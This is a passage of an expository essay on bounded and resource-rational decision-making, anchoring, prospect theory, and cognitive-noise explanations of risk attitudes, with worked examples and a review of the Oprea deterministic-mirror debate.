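Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply bounded optimality to people. For a single decision, the best heuristic h* is the one, among those a human brain can carry out, with the highest value of

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental effort

Lieder and Griffiths use this formula to work out how people might think, in five steps:

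1. Describe the problem that some part of the mind solves, and its ideal solution.
2. Propose which methods the mind could use to approximate that solution, what they cost and how much accuracy is worth.
3. Find the method with the best balance of accuracy and cost.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. If they disagree, revise the description of the problem or of the mind's limits and repeat, unless the assumptions are already realistic enough.

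This method can supply the aspiration level that Simon left to trial and error. Lieder's *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality* describes a program that searched for the best way to choose between several gambles. Looking at one possible payoff cost the equivalent of $0.01, and no payoff exceeded $0.25. When one outcome was much more likely than the rest, the program found a heuristic that checks only the payoff for that outcome, one gamble at a time, and takes the first gamble whose payoff reaches about $0.16. In a later experiment, people used this heuristic very often in the settings where it was best. Satisficing is optimal here, but only because the experimenters had fixed the costs and the range of payoffs.

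The analysis takes the brain's resources as given. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) offers a way to drop this assumption, because its framework covers agents that choose how much cognitive capacity to pay for.

### Anchoring

In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed. They then asked the subjects to estimate the percentage. People who had seen a high number gave higher estimates, although they knew that the number was random. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from an anchor and usually adjust too little.

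Lieder and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, argue that it can be sensible to stop adjusting an estimate early. In their model, a person starts at an initial value, the anchor, and repeatedly considers a small change. They are more likely to accept the change if the new value seems more plausible than the current one. After enough steps, the estimate is right on average and the anchor no longer matters. But every step takes time, so the best number of steps minimises the sum of a penalty for time and the expected penalty for error.

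A simplified version shows why some bias remains. Suppose the anchor is 20 units from the truth, each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap, and the penalty for each unit of error is 10 points. The first step reduces the error by 4 units and so saves 40 points, the second saves 32, and the savings keep shrinking. If the person loses 10 points per step, they should stop after seven steps, still about 4 units from the truth. If they lose 20 points per step, they should stop after four, about 8 units away. In both cases the estimate is still biased toward the anchor. The model therefore predicts that people adjust less when the penalty for taking time is higher and more when the penalty for error is higher.

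Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested this prediction online. Participants saw when a commuter reached a bus stop and predicted when he would get on a bus. Thinking time was either free or cost 30 points a second, and errors were either free or cost 10 points per unit. Each participant faced all four combinations. In the first experiment, with 24 participants after exclusions, people had to find their own starting point. In the second, with 43, they first had to say whether the commuter would leave before or after a particular time, which served as the anchor. The researchers estimated how far people moved from their starting point towards the correct answer:

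| Costs | Own anchor | Supplied anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Only errors costly | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Neither costly | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Both costly | 42.5% | 32.0% |
| Only time costly | 19.6% | 24.5% |

In both experiments, people adjusted most when only errors were penalized and least when only time was penalized, as the model predicts. The size of the adjustments is harder to interpret because nobody could know exactly when the bus would leave. Someone who predicted the average delay every time would overestimate short delays and underestimate long ones, even without an anchor. Unpredictability therefore accounts for part of the apparent bias, but it does not explain why that bias changes with the penalties.

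Two other results fit the model less well. When people lost points only for taking time, answering at once earned the most points, but they still adjusted by a fifth or more. Perhaps they cared about accuracy for its own sake, which the point system leaves out. The supplied anchors also had a surprisingly small effect. The high and low anchors were one bus apart, or 20 minutes in the paper's example timetable. If people had started from those times and moved 30% of the way to the truth, their predictions would have differed by about 14 minutes. The actual averages, 12.1 and 10.0 minutes, differed by only about 2, so most people must have started from somewhere else.

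Lieder and colleagues also point out that they used only two levels of each cost, so their results can't distinguish a gradual trade-off from a switch between a fast way of estimating and a slow one.

Evidence from other experiments is mixed. The 2017 model accounts for ten known findings about anchoring, including larger biases under time pressure, after drinking alcohol and among people who know little about the subject. But *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* found no increase in anchoring when people woke groggy during the night, which is the opposite of what the model predicts if tired people make fewer adjustments. Teovanović (2019), in *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect*, found that susceptibility to anchors was only weakly related to intelligence and to the tendency to reflect. The time and effort needed to adjust an estimate probably contribute to anchoring, but there is no good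 evidence that they are the whole cause or that people choose exactly the right amount of adjustment.

### Softmax choice from information costs

Random choices can also result from saving effort. Suppose an agent has a default policy q, which gives the probability that it would choose each option without examining any of them. To choose differently, it needs information about the options. A standard measure of how much it needs is the sum of p(a) ln[p(a)/q(a)] over all options a, where p is the agent's actual policy. This quantity is zero when p equals q, and it grows as the two move apart. If information costs 1/β per unit, the agent should choose p to maximise

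Σ p(a)U(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) ln[p(a)/q(a)]

Now imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from one option to another. At the maximum, no such move can help, which means that U(a) − (1/β) ln[p(a)/q(a)] must have the same value for every option. Solving for p(a), and requiring the probabilities to sum to 1, gives

p(a) = q(a) exp(βU(a)) / Σ q(b) exp(βU(b))

where the sum runs over all options b. If the default gives every option the same probability, q cancels and the result is ordinary softmax choice.

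The person who chose an option worth 10 over one worth 8 on 70% of occasions had a β of about 0.42. If her default is to choose each option with equal probability, her choices have an expected utility of 9.4 and an information cost of about 0.19, for a net value of 9.21. Always choosing the better option would yield 10 but have an information cost of 1.64, for a net value of 8.36. Choosing at random would yield 9 with no information cost. So if her information costs are this high, choosing the worse option 30% of the time is the best she can do.

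Her choice depends on the default as well as the utilities. If habit gives the worse option a probability of 90%, she takes the better one only 21% of the time at the same β. Bhui, Lai and Gershman (2021) conclude in *Resource-rational decision making* that random errors and biases can come from the same trade-off. When information is harder to process, choices become less sensitive to value and follow the default more closely.

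An analyst who could pick any default could explain almost any set of choices. Rational inattention, a theory that the economist Christopher Sims introduced in 2003, removes this freedom. The agent does not know the state of the world and decides how much to learn about it, paying for the information that its actions reflect. In Matějka and McKay's model, the best policy then has the form

p(a | x) ∝ q(a) exp(βU(a, x))

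where x is the state and q(a) is how often the agent chooses a, averaged over all states. The default is therefore the agent's own average behaviour, and it depends on the agent's beliefs and on what is at stake.

As a result, adding an option can make an existing one more popular, which ordinary softmax does not allow. Suppose an office worker always eats at a reliable canteen. A food truck outside is better on some days and worse on others, but checking its menu isn't worth the trouble. Then a café opens that is excellent on the truck's bad days and terrible on its good ones. Now she has a reason to check the truck's menu, and on days when it looks good she eats there.

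However, the theory is a poor model of limited computation, because it counts the resources an agent uses to learn about the world but assumes the agent can do mathematics without using any. For example, the 10³⁰th digit of π carries at most 3.3 bits of information, no more than one roll of a ten-sided die, yet working it out would take an enormous calculation.

### Deciding how to decide

If thinking takes time and effort, so does deciding how much to think. An agent that considers whether a calculation is worth doing could first have considered whether that question was worth considering, and so on without end. The economist Barton Lipman's 1991 paper *How to Decide How to Decide How to…* gives conditions under which a model can include the whole hierarchy of decisions, so that adding another level changes nothing. This makes the regress mathematically manageable, but a person with ten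 minutes to choose a route still can't work through infinitely many levels.

Bounded optimality ends the regress by separating the agent from whoever optimises it. The designer of the mail sorter did the planning in advance, and the machine only runs the result. For people, Lieder and Griffiths give the designer's role to evolution, childhood development and learning, which they think have already found good heuristics for most decisions.

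There is evidence that learning helps people choose how to think through a problem. Lieder describes a model in which people learn to predict, from simple features of a problem, how much reward each strategy will bring and how long it will take. They can then pick a strategy with one quick calculation. In experiments, people learned to think more if they had at first thought too little, and less if they had thought too much.

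This answer explains how people could have good heuristics without solving the optimisation problem themselves. It does not establish that the heuristics are optimal, because evolution and learning are also searches with limited time. The best heuristic may be as hard to find through them as by any other method. Lieder and Griffiths concede that people's heuristics are unlikely to be perfectly resource-rational, and that people may need heuristics for choosing heuristics.

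Isaac Davis's *Rational representations of uncertainty* raises a related difficulty for resource-rational models, many of which assume that people approximate the ideal solution to a statistical problem, often by imagining a few random samples. For many such problems, no fast method can guarantee an answer within a fixed margin of error. Even where approximation is feasible, a rule of thumb unrelated to the ideal solution may do better for the same effort.

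Davis adds that people can change how they represent a problem. A commuter who drives the same route every day may do best by memorising a list of turns, while a taxi driver needs a map. A researcher who assumes that both use maps, and then looks for the most efficient way to read one, will model the commuter incorrectly. Davis recommends optimising the representation and the method together, which makes the researcher's problem even harder. If a model then fails, people may have fallen short of the optimum, or the researcher may not have found it.

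### Can any behaviour be made to look optimal?

The fifth step of resource-rational analysis lets researchers revise their assumptions about how much effort thinking takes when a prediction fails. Critics worry that enough revision will make any behaviour look like the best use of some set of resources. For example, if someone ignores a free and easily read warning, researchers could assume that reading takes that person a lot of effort.

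Several commentaries published with Lieder and Griffiths' article concern this freedom. The cognitive scientist Christopher Bates and colleagues objected that the method puts no limit on what counts as a constraint, so models of different abilities may have nothing in common. They preferred to derive the constraints from information theory. The psychologist Dobromir Rahnev accepted the method as a research tool but warned against going on to claim that people really are resource-rational. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus argued that limits on computation explain only some of people's failings.

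Lieder and Griffiths largely agree with Rahnev's distinction. They call resource rationality a methodological device and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. On this reading, no experiment could refute the approach as a whole, because it is a method. Experiments can still refute particular models, provided the costs are fixed beforehand, as in the bus experiments.

Researchers using some of these models have found that people do fall short of resource-rationality. Lieder reports that in the experiments with gambles, where the researchers had set the price of looking at each payoff, people's decisions were on average at most 88% as resource-rational as they could be. Lieder and Griffiths cite research in which people judged whether more dots were moving left or right and earned points for speed and accuracy. Participants gathered too much evidence before answering,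 whereas the usual complaint is that people decide too hastily.

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, goes further and defends the revisions themselves. He compares the method to research on gravity after Newton. Astronomers calculated how a planet should move if only the known forces acted on it, and treated any discrepancy as a clue to something they had left out. Similarly, a researcher calculates how people would behave with the known mental limits, and treats any mismatch as a clue to a limit that nobody had identified. The new limit goes into the next model, which produces new mismatches. Assuming optimality can therefore be useful even if people are not optimal.

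The history of astronomy also shows that this defence needs independent evidence. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers inferred that another planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Some astronomers also proposed a planet called Vulcan to explain deviations in Mercury's path, but it did not exist. Each proposed planet fitted the discrepancy it was meant to explain, so astronomers needed other kinds of observations to tell which was real. A hidden mental burden should likewise be tested against behaviour it was not proposed to explain. If the participants in the bus experiment adjusted their guesses because they valued accuracy for its own sake, the value inferred from their predictions should also explain how long they think about other problems when nobody pays them to be right.

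## Are departures from the model biases, random errors or both?

Economists have long explained odd choices about risk in two ways. Some explain predictable biases by replacing expected utility with another way of valuing gambles. Others explain inconsistent choices by keeping expected utility and assuming that people make random mistakes when they apply it. For decades, most researchers treated bias and inconsistency as separate problems.

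### Prospect theory

The best-known theory of bias is prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992. In this theory, people value gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they already have, and each extra dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. Losses matter more than gains of the same size (loss aversion), 2.25 times as much in the 1992 estimates. People also replace probabilities with decision weights, which are too high for small probabilities and too low for large ones. In the same estimates, a 1% chance of a gain gets a weight of 5.5% and a 99% chance gets 91%.

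One of the 1979 problems shows why the reference point matters. Kahneman and Tversky asked one group to imagine receiving 1,000 Israeli pounds and then choosing between 500 more for certain and a coin flip that would add 1,000 or nothing. In this group, 84% chose the sure gain. A second group imagined receiving 2,000 and then choosing between a certain loss of 500 and a coin flip that would lose 1,000 or nothing. In that group, 69% chose the coin flip. Both groups were choosing between 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000, so anyone who cared only about final wealth would have answered both problems the same way. Kahneman and Tversky called this switch from avoiding risk with gains to taking it with losses the reflection effect.

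People also give small probabilities too much decision weight, so they like long shots at a gain and pay to avoid small risks of a loss. The same person may therefore buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Together with the reflection effect, this overweighting produces the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes.

Loss aversion explains why many people refuse a coin flip that wins $110 or loses $100. Ordinary risk aversion, in which each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, is a poor explanation. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that an expected-utility maximiser who refuses this bet at every level of wealth must also refuse a coin flip that could lose $1,000, however large the possible win.

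The original version of prospect theory has no random element. It predicts that someone who faces the same two gambles ten times will make the same choice each time, and that averaging the choices of many such people would not remove the bias.

### Standard preferences with random error

But people do change their answers, and in the 1990s several economists asked how much of the odd behaviour was error. John Hey and Chris Orme concluded in 1994 that expected utility plus noise described their subjects reasonably well. Such models, including softmax choice, add a random amount to each option's exact expected utility.

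These models predict that people will be inconsistent, especially when two options are close in value, but that their errors will mostly cancel. If a gamble is worth $10 to someone, the values she states for it should average about $10 over many repetitions. When she chooses between two options, she should take the better one more than half the time. Errors cancel less fully near the end of a scale, because someone who considers a ticket almost worthless can err much further upwards than downwards.

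Random error can also distort the link between tastes and choices. Suppose two people choose between a certain $4 and a coin flip between $2 and $10. One has the utility function −1/x, and the other, who is more risk-averse, has −1/(3x³). Both prefer the certain $4, but the difference in expected utility is 0.05 for the first person and only about 0.016 for the second. If both choose by softmax with β = 20, the first gambles 27% of the time and the second 42%. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) shows that the more risk-averse person can still gamble more often even when the amount of noise differs between people or between menus.

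Many researchers combine the two approaches by adding a random term to prospect theory's values. The combined model can fit both the average choice and the variation around it, but it needs separate parameters for each. It therefore gives no reason to expect that people who choose more erratically will also be more biased.

### How random noise produces a bias

Cognitive-noise models put the randomness at an earlier stage, in the mind's picture of the quantities involved. Suppose someone has to judge a quantity x, such as the number of marbles in a jar. Experience has taught her to expect jars with a mean of μ and a variance of τ² (her prior). A glance gives her a noisy reading s, which is right on average and has a variance of σ². If both distributions are normal, the probability of x given her reading is proportional to

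exp[−(x − μ)²/(2τ²)] × exp[−(s − x)²/(2σ²)]

This is largest where the pull of the prior balances the pull of the reading:

(x − μ)/τ² = (s − x)/σ²

Solving for x gives

best estimate = λs + (1 − λ)μ, where λ = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

The distribution is symmetric, so its peak is also its mean, which is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error.

Now let μ be 50 and let the two variances be equal, so that λ is ½. The noise in her readings then causes both a bias and a random error in her estimates. When a jar holds 10 marbles, her readings average 10, but her estimates average 30, which is 20 too high. When it holds 90, her estimates average 70, which is 20 too low. Her estimates for the same jar also vary. For the jar of 10, a reading of 16 leads to an estimate of 33 and a reading of 4 to an estimate of 27.

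If both standard deviations are 20, shrinking her readings towards 50 halves her average squared error, from 400 to 200. Her estimates get worse for unusual jars, but she seldom sees one. For the jar of 10, her average squared error rises from 400 to 500.

Noisier readings make her estimates more biased. If the standard deviation of her readings doubles to 40, λ falls to 0.2, and her estimates for jars of 10 and 90 average 42 and 58. Her answers also become slightly less variable because she gives her readings so little weight, so consistent answers may come from someone who has barely looked at the jar.

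People do judge quantities in roughly this way. *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2021) describes experiments in which people estimate the number of dots in a display without counting. They overestimate small numbers and underestimate large ones. The point where overestimation turns into underestimation depends on the range of numbers in the experiment, as it should if people adjust their prior. The estimates are more compressed when a second task takes up some of their attention.

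### Small gambles

Khaw and colleagues applied the same idea to money. They assumed that the mind represents amounts on a logarithmic scale, so that $10 and $11 are as easy to confuse as $100 and $110. The formula above then applies to the logarithms. If λ is 0.91, a prize twice as large as a sure sum typically seems only 1.88 times as large. Someone who wants only to maximise her expected winnings, and who knows that her chance is exactly 50%, will then find a coin flip for $10 slightly worse than a certain $5. In general, she is indifferent between a sure sum C and a probability p of winning X when

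X/C = (1/p)^(1/λ)

A bet that pays X with probability p is fair against a certain amount C when X/C = 1/p. Any noise makes the decision-maker require a higher ratio, so she looks risk-averse. In a 1951 experiment by Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee, one subject was indifferent between keeping 5 cents and a coin flip that paid about 10.7 cents, or 7% more than the fair prize of 10 cents. This fits the model with λ = 0.91. The model implies the same 7% premium at any stake, so it avoids Rabin's problem, in which slight caution about cents implies absurd caution about thousands of dollars.

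To test the model, Khaw and colleagues gave 20 Columbia students several hundred choices each between a sure sum of $5.55 to $31.40 and a 58% chance of a prize worth one to four times as much. The amounts were awkward, to discourage exact arithmetic, and each choice came up several times in random order. As the model predicts, how often students gambled depended almost entirely on the ratio of the prize to the sure sum, with some deviation at $31.40. The model also fitted better than expected utility with random error, which had the same number of adjustable parameters (two).

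The average choices alone could not have shown that noisy perception caused the risk aversion, because someone with perfect perception and a utility of X^0.91 for winnings would have exactly the same points of indifference. Stronger evidence is that students whose choices were more erratic also tended to be more risk-averse, a finding other researchers replicated. Barretto-Garcia, de Hollander and colleagues (2023), in *Individual Risk Attitudes Arise From Noise in Neurocognitive Magnitude Representations*, used brain scans to measure how precisely people represented numbers in a task without gambling. People with more precise representations were less erratic and less risk-averse in separate financial choices.

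The model also produces the reflection effect. If a loss twice as large seems only 1.88 times as large, a coin flip that might lose $10 seems slightly better than a certain loss of $5.

The size of the stakes does seem to matter in other settings. Charles Holt and Susan Laury found in 2002 that people became more risk-averse when the experimenters greatly increased real stakes. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, found that risk attitudes changed with the stakes when people had to name a price for a lottery. They argue that noise explains this too, and that the effect should be weaker when people choose between two options. This might be because a person choosing between two large amounts underestimates both, so the errors partly offset each other, but nothing offsets the error when she names a price for one.

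### Cognitive uncertainty

People whose judgments are noisy may be aware of it. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, asked 500 people online to value lottery tickets that paid between $15 and $25 with a probability of 1% to 99%. After each answer, people reported how certain they were that the ticket's true value to them was within 50 cents of their answer. Cognitive uncertainty is 100% minus this certainty, so a person who is 70% certain has a cognitive uncertainty of 30%. People reported some uncertainty about 83% of their valuations.

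Uncertain people responded much less to the odds. When the chance of winning rose by 10 percentage points, valuations with no uncertainty rose by about 7% of the prize, and valuations with 50% uncertainty rose by about 4%. On the fitted line, a 5% chance of $20 was worth about $4.70 to people with no uncertainty and nearly $7 to people with 50% uncertainty. A 95% chance was worth about $17.80 and $14 respectively. Uncertain people therefore took more risk when winning was unlikely and less when it was likely. A general liking or dislike of risk would not produce both patterns. The median valuation with no uncertainty showed almost no probability weighting.

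Enke and Graeber also made gambles harder to value without changing the odds, for example by writing 10% as (7×6/2 − 11)%. People became less certain, and their valuations became less sensitive to the probability. Prospect theory's decision weights cannot explain this change because they depend only on the probability. Another 500 people estimated how likely it was that some coloured balls had come from one bag rather than another, a task with a correct answer. The less certain they were, the closer their estimates were to 50%.

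When people valued the same ticket twice, those who reported more uncertainty tended to change their answers more, but the correlation was only 0.27. Enke and Graeber point out that the averages also fit a cruder explanation, in which people sometimes answer at random. Suppose a person correctly reports a jar of 10 half the time and otherwise names a random number, with an average of 50. Her answers average 30, just as they would if she shifted every reading halfway toward 50. Researchers would have to look at the spread of individual answers to tell the two explanations apart.

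### Weaker responses in thirty experiments

Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Attenuation*, looked for the same pattern well beyond gambling. They use "behavioural attenuation" to mean that people respond less to something that matters when they are unsure of their best decision. Each of their 30 online experiments varied one quantity over several rounds, usually eleven. For example, people decided how much to work at different wages, how much to save at different interest rates, or how strongly to support a policy that would cause more or less inflation. Including follow-up experiments, about 8,200 people made nearly 89,000 decisions.

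Higher uncertainty went with a weaker response in 28 of the 30 experiments, or 93%. The relationship was statistically significant at the 10% level in 26 of them, and the two exceptions were close to zero. The 2025 abstract described the relationship as significant in 93% of experiments, but Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2026) dropped the word "significant" from a later version. On average, the response was a third weaker at 50% uncertainty than at zero, and in the experiment on wages it was 87% weaker.

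Unusual preferences could explain some of these results, but not those of the eight experiments that had correct answers. In one of these, people divided a coach's time between two racehorses, given the share of each horse's prize money that the coach would receive. In all eight, people responded less than they should have, and the most uncertain people responded least. Raising the incentives tenfold in five of the experiments made little difference.

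Most of the weakening seems to come from the same person being sure in some rounds and unsure in others, rather than from some people being vaguer or less attentive than others throughout. When Enke and colleagues used each person's average uncertainty instead of their uncertainty about each decision, the weakening fell from 33% to about 9%. People were usually certain in the easiest cases, such as a wage of zero, and became less certain as the wage moved away from zero. Their decisions were also most sensitive near these easy cases. This offers a partial explanation for why the first few dollars gained or lost matter most, as prospect theory assumes.

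Researchers disagree about how many anomalies noise can explain. In their review *Behavioral Signatures of Cognitive Noise*, Oprea and Woodford (August 2026) argue that it explains many of the most important ones in behavioural economics. They add that the brain puts its limited precision where it is most useful, so the amount of bias should depend on the setting. For example, Cary Frydman and Lawrence Jin found that people choose between lotteries more consistently when the payoffs vary over a narrower range. Enke (2024) is more cautious in *The Cognitive Turn in Behavioral Economics*. He lists noisy approximation as one of five ways people simplify decisions, alongside others such as thinking in categories and avoiding options that are hard to assess. He also believes that many anomalies reflect genuine preferences.

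### When noise makes responses stronger

Noise in memory can strengthen a response. The weight λ also depends on the prior, which has a higher variance when a person remembers the past poorly. Suppose a shopkeeper would have a prior with a variance of 10 if she remembered her past sales accurately, and this month's sales are a noisy signal with a variance of 90. She should move her forecast by $1 for every $10 of surprise. If her poor memory raises the variance of the prior to 60, λ rises from 0.1 to 0.4, and she moves it by $4. She would appear to overreact to an observer who has the full sales records.

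Azeredo da Silveira, Sung and Woodford (2024), in *Optimally Imprecise Memory and Biased Forecasts*, derive this kind of overreaction from a limit on memory. Sung (2024), in *Macroeconomic Expectations and Cognitive Noise*, combines noisy memory with noisy attention to new information, and finds that the combination better matches the errors in real economic forecasts. Prat-Carrabin and Woodford (2024), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Inference from Sequential Data*, find both errors in a single task, in which people watched a series of events and estimated their probability. They reacted too little after a few observations and too much after many.

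Allowing noise in either new information or memory makes the theory more widely applicable and harder to refute. Noise in new information weakens the response to that information, while noise in memory strengthens it. A researcher who chooses where to put the noise after seeing the data can therefore explain either result. The theory makes a testable prediction only if a separate measurement shows where the noise is.

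The simple formula also assumes that errors are normally distributed and independent from one occasion to the next, but *Noise in Cognition* (2025) reviews evidence that they are neither. If errors persist, averaging a person's answers over an afternoon will not remove them, and an observer may mistake a slowly changing random error for a bias.

### What the noise leaves out

Shrinkage explains why people respond too little to things that matter, but many well-known anomalies are responses to things that should not matter, such as the wording of a question. Enke and colleagues set these aside, though they did run one experiment in which the best decision did not depend on the quantity they varied, and found no significant relationship with uncertainty. They also note that people may respond too strongly when something changes category, as when a price falls to zero.

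The basic model of Khaw and colleagues also doesn't explain loss aversion. It assumes that the mind represents gains and losses with the same noise and the same prior. Someone offered a coin flip between winning $110 and losing $100 would therefore usually accept, because they would shrink both amounts but still find the gain larger more often than not. Many people refuse such bets, so they must have some other reason.

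In *Noise and Bias*, Alos Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Garagnani (2025) argue for modelling noise together with the biases that come from mental shortcuts. Reference points also remain useful. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that in one set of risky choices, a model with reference points could be statistically rejected for only 1.4% of subjects, a far smaller share than for general random utility models. However, the model allowed each subject their own reference points, which gave it a lot of flexibility to fit the data.

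The noise model leaves researchers similarly free to choose its prior. Enke and Graeber assume only that people's default answer lies somewhere in the middle, and don't explain where it comes from. Khaw and colleagues assume that people have the same expectations about the prize as about the sure sum, and the caution their model predicts depends largely on this assumption. In their experiment, the prizes ran from one to four times the sure sum, with a geometric midpoint of two. A bet with a 58% chance of winning is fair when the prize is about 1.72 times the sure sum. A student who had learned the actual range of prizes would therefore have overestimated the ratio in a fair bet, pulling it towards two, and would have leaned slightly towards gambling. The same noise can thus produce caution or boldness, depending on what people expect. Experimenters could test this by showing one group mostly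 generous prizes and another mostly poor ones, then offering both groups the same bets.

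## Can a mistake be told apart from a preference?

Ann and Ben both turn down a coin flip that would win them $16 or lose them $10. Ann dislikes losing money and would turn it down however long she thought about it. Ben has not worked out what the bet is worth, and would accept it if he had. A financial adviser should respect Ann's choice and explain the bet to Ben, but a record of their choices would not show the difference between them. Cognitive noise adds to the difficulty because it can produce the same choices as a real dislike of risk.

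### Lotteries without risk

One approach is to take the risk out of a gamble and see whether people still treat it as risky. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, described gambles as sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 10 boxes contain $25 each and the other 90 are empty. If the experimenter opens one box at random and pays what is inside, the set is a lottery with a 10% chance of $25. Under Oprea's other rule, the experimenter opens every box and pays the total divided by 100, so the same set pays $2.50 for certain. Oprea calls this a "deterministic mirror" of the lottery. Anyone who values the mirror at anything other than $2.50 is making a mistake, whatever they think of risk.

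In the main experiment, 184 people online considered 12 sets of boxes under both rules. About half saw all the lotteries first, and the rest saw all the mirrors first. For most sets, they went down a list of rising dollar amounts and marked where they began to prefer the money to the boxes.

People valued the lotteries as prospect theory predicts, paying too much for unlikely gains and too little for likely ones, with the reverse for losses. They made the same errors with the mirrors, where this fourfold pattern was on average 97% as strong and loss aversion was about 80% as strong. In the loss-aversion part of the experiment, half the boxes contained a loss of $10 or $15, and people stated how large the gain in the other half had to be before they would accept the set. If the gain is $16 and the loss is $10, the mirror pays $3 for certain, so refusing it means giving up $3 for nothing.

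The people who departed most from expected value in the lotteries also tended to depart most from it in the mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. Oprea classified 82% of the subjects as showing the pattern in mirrors, and only 14% as showing it in lotteries alone. He concluded that much of what prospect theory describes is mistakes people make because lotteries are complex, meaning difficult or laborious to value. If so, these patterns reveal little about people's tastes for risk, and governments should not design policies to accommodate them.

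Oprea suggests that people avoid the effort of working out how to approach the problem. The arithmetic does not seem to be the difficulty, since using 4 boxes instead of 100 made little difference. Better incentives helped somewhat. When university students did the experiment for five times the stakes, the fourfold pattern was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 54% as strong.

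### Were the subjects confused?

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu re-analysed Oprea's data in 2025 and blamed the results on a confusing experiment. Simonsohn summarised their case on the research blog Data Colada. Subjects answered four multiple-choice questions about each of the two payment rules before valuing the boxes under it, and 75% got at least one of the eight questions wrong. Among those who got all eight right, the median valuation of each mirror was at or near its true value, while the median valuations of the lotteries still followed prospect theory.

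Simonsohn also points to answers that make no sense under either rule. About 21% of Oprea's subjects valued 10 boxes of $25 more highly than 90 boxes of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier studies of lotteries. Such carelessness can produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Someone who picks a random value between $0 and $25 will give $12.50 on average, which is far too much for a 10% chance of $25 and far too little for a 90% chance.

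Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the critics' result depends on using the median. Among the subjects who made no errors, the means still show the fourfold pattern and loss aversion in the mirrors. About three quarters of the deviations from the true value are also in the direction prospect theory predicts, whether or not the subjects who made errors are included.

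Both sides can be right about the numbers. Suppose 60% of people value the mirror of a 10% chance at exactly $2.50, and the other 40% answer at random. The median is $2.50, but the mean is $6.50. About 90% of the random answers would be above $2.50, so most of the deviations would be in the same direction. So neither the mean nor the direction of the deviations can distinguish a shared shortcut from careless clicking.

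Oprea also disputes that the questions measure confusion. He wrote them to train people, who had to correct each wrong answer before moving on. The error rate for mirrors fell by more than half from the first question to the last, and only 10% of subjects consistently answered the relevant questions as if a mirror were a lottery. People who made more errors in training also departed further from expected value in both lotteries and mirrors. Mistaking mirrors for lotteries would affect only the mirrors, so it can't explain the larger departures in lotteries.

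Low effort could explain why people misvalue the mirrors, and the two sides disagree about this less than they first appear to. The critics treat careless answers as measurement error. Oprea responds in *Reply to Data Colada* that he designed the mirrors to detect such answers, because people who find a valuation difficult may answer carelessly. The critics add in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper* that noisy subjects could produce the correlation between mirrors and lotteries, since someone who clicks at random will do so in both. Oprea finds a similar correlation among people who made no training errors, but by Simonsohn's count 12.4% of that group still gave incoherent valuations. Sohn (2025) reports in *New Comment on Oprea (2024)* that people who valued 90 boxes above 10 boxes valued the mirrors much closer to their true worth.

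Earlier studies had a lower rate of incoherent answers, which suggests that they suffered less from this carelessness. A simpler task provides another check. When people choose between $2.50 for certain and a 10% chance of $25, random answers push the results towards an even split and do not create a fourfold pattern. In Wu's experiment with such choices, people took more risks on unlikely gains than on likely ones when the options were lotteries, but not when they were mirrors. However, only half of them took the 10% lottery, so the lottery results fit prospect theory imperfectly.

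### What a shared pattern implies

In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) accepts that people can make the same errors with and without risk, but objects to what Oprea infers from this. Kahneman and Tversky never presented prospect theory as rational, and wrote in 1979 that its departures from expected utility must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences. They also derived the theory from general features of perception, such as how people judge a room's temperature by comparison with what they are used to. On this view, finding the same patterns in riskless tasks supports prospect theory.

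The dispute is partly about the word "preference". Most economists use it for whatever ranking a person's choices reveal, including a foolish one. Oprea reserves it for the ranking that should count when judging the person's welfare. Wakker argues that under Oprea's definition, the claim that prospect theory does not describe true preferences only repeats what Kahneman and Tversky believed, and that under the usual definition the claim is false. Simonsohn makes a similar complaint, and Oprea replies that prospect theory has always had two interpretations, as a description of tastes and as a description of shortcuts, and that his own evidence favours shortcuts.

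Oprea and Wakker agree that the pattern is irrational and differ mainly on how new that conclusion is. But neither shows that a particular person who refuses a gamble is making a mistake, because people may have different reasons for undervaluing a lottery and its mirror.

### Three tests of the same choices

Bernheim and colleagues compared three ways of detecting improvable choices, in experiments with more than 4,000 subjects and 74,000 decisions. The first is to look for documented misunderstandings of the options, and the second is to ask people how confident they are. The third, pattern matching, uses Oprea's logic and involves checking whether a pattern in risky choices also appears as errors in a similar task with a right answer.

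In the risky tasks, people chose between a certain amount and a chance of winning $30. The certain amount was $1 more or $1 less than the gamble's expected value, equally often, so someone who cared only about expected winnings would take it half the time. For example, an 80% chance of $30 is worth $24 on average, and people compared it with either $25 or $23. In the riskless version, a certain payment written as a formula, such as 0.8 × $30, replaced the gamble.

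Bernheim and colleagues also tested the common ratio effect. Many people prefer a certain $25 to an 80% chance of $30. When both chances are divided by five, the options become a 20% chance of $25 and a 16% chance of $30, and more people choose the larger prize. This switch violates the independence axiom, because the change mixes both options with the same 80% chance of nothing.

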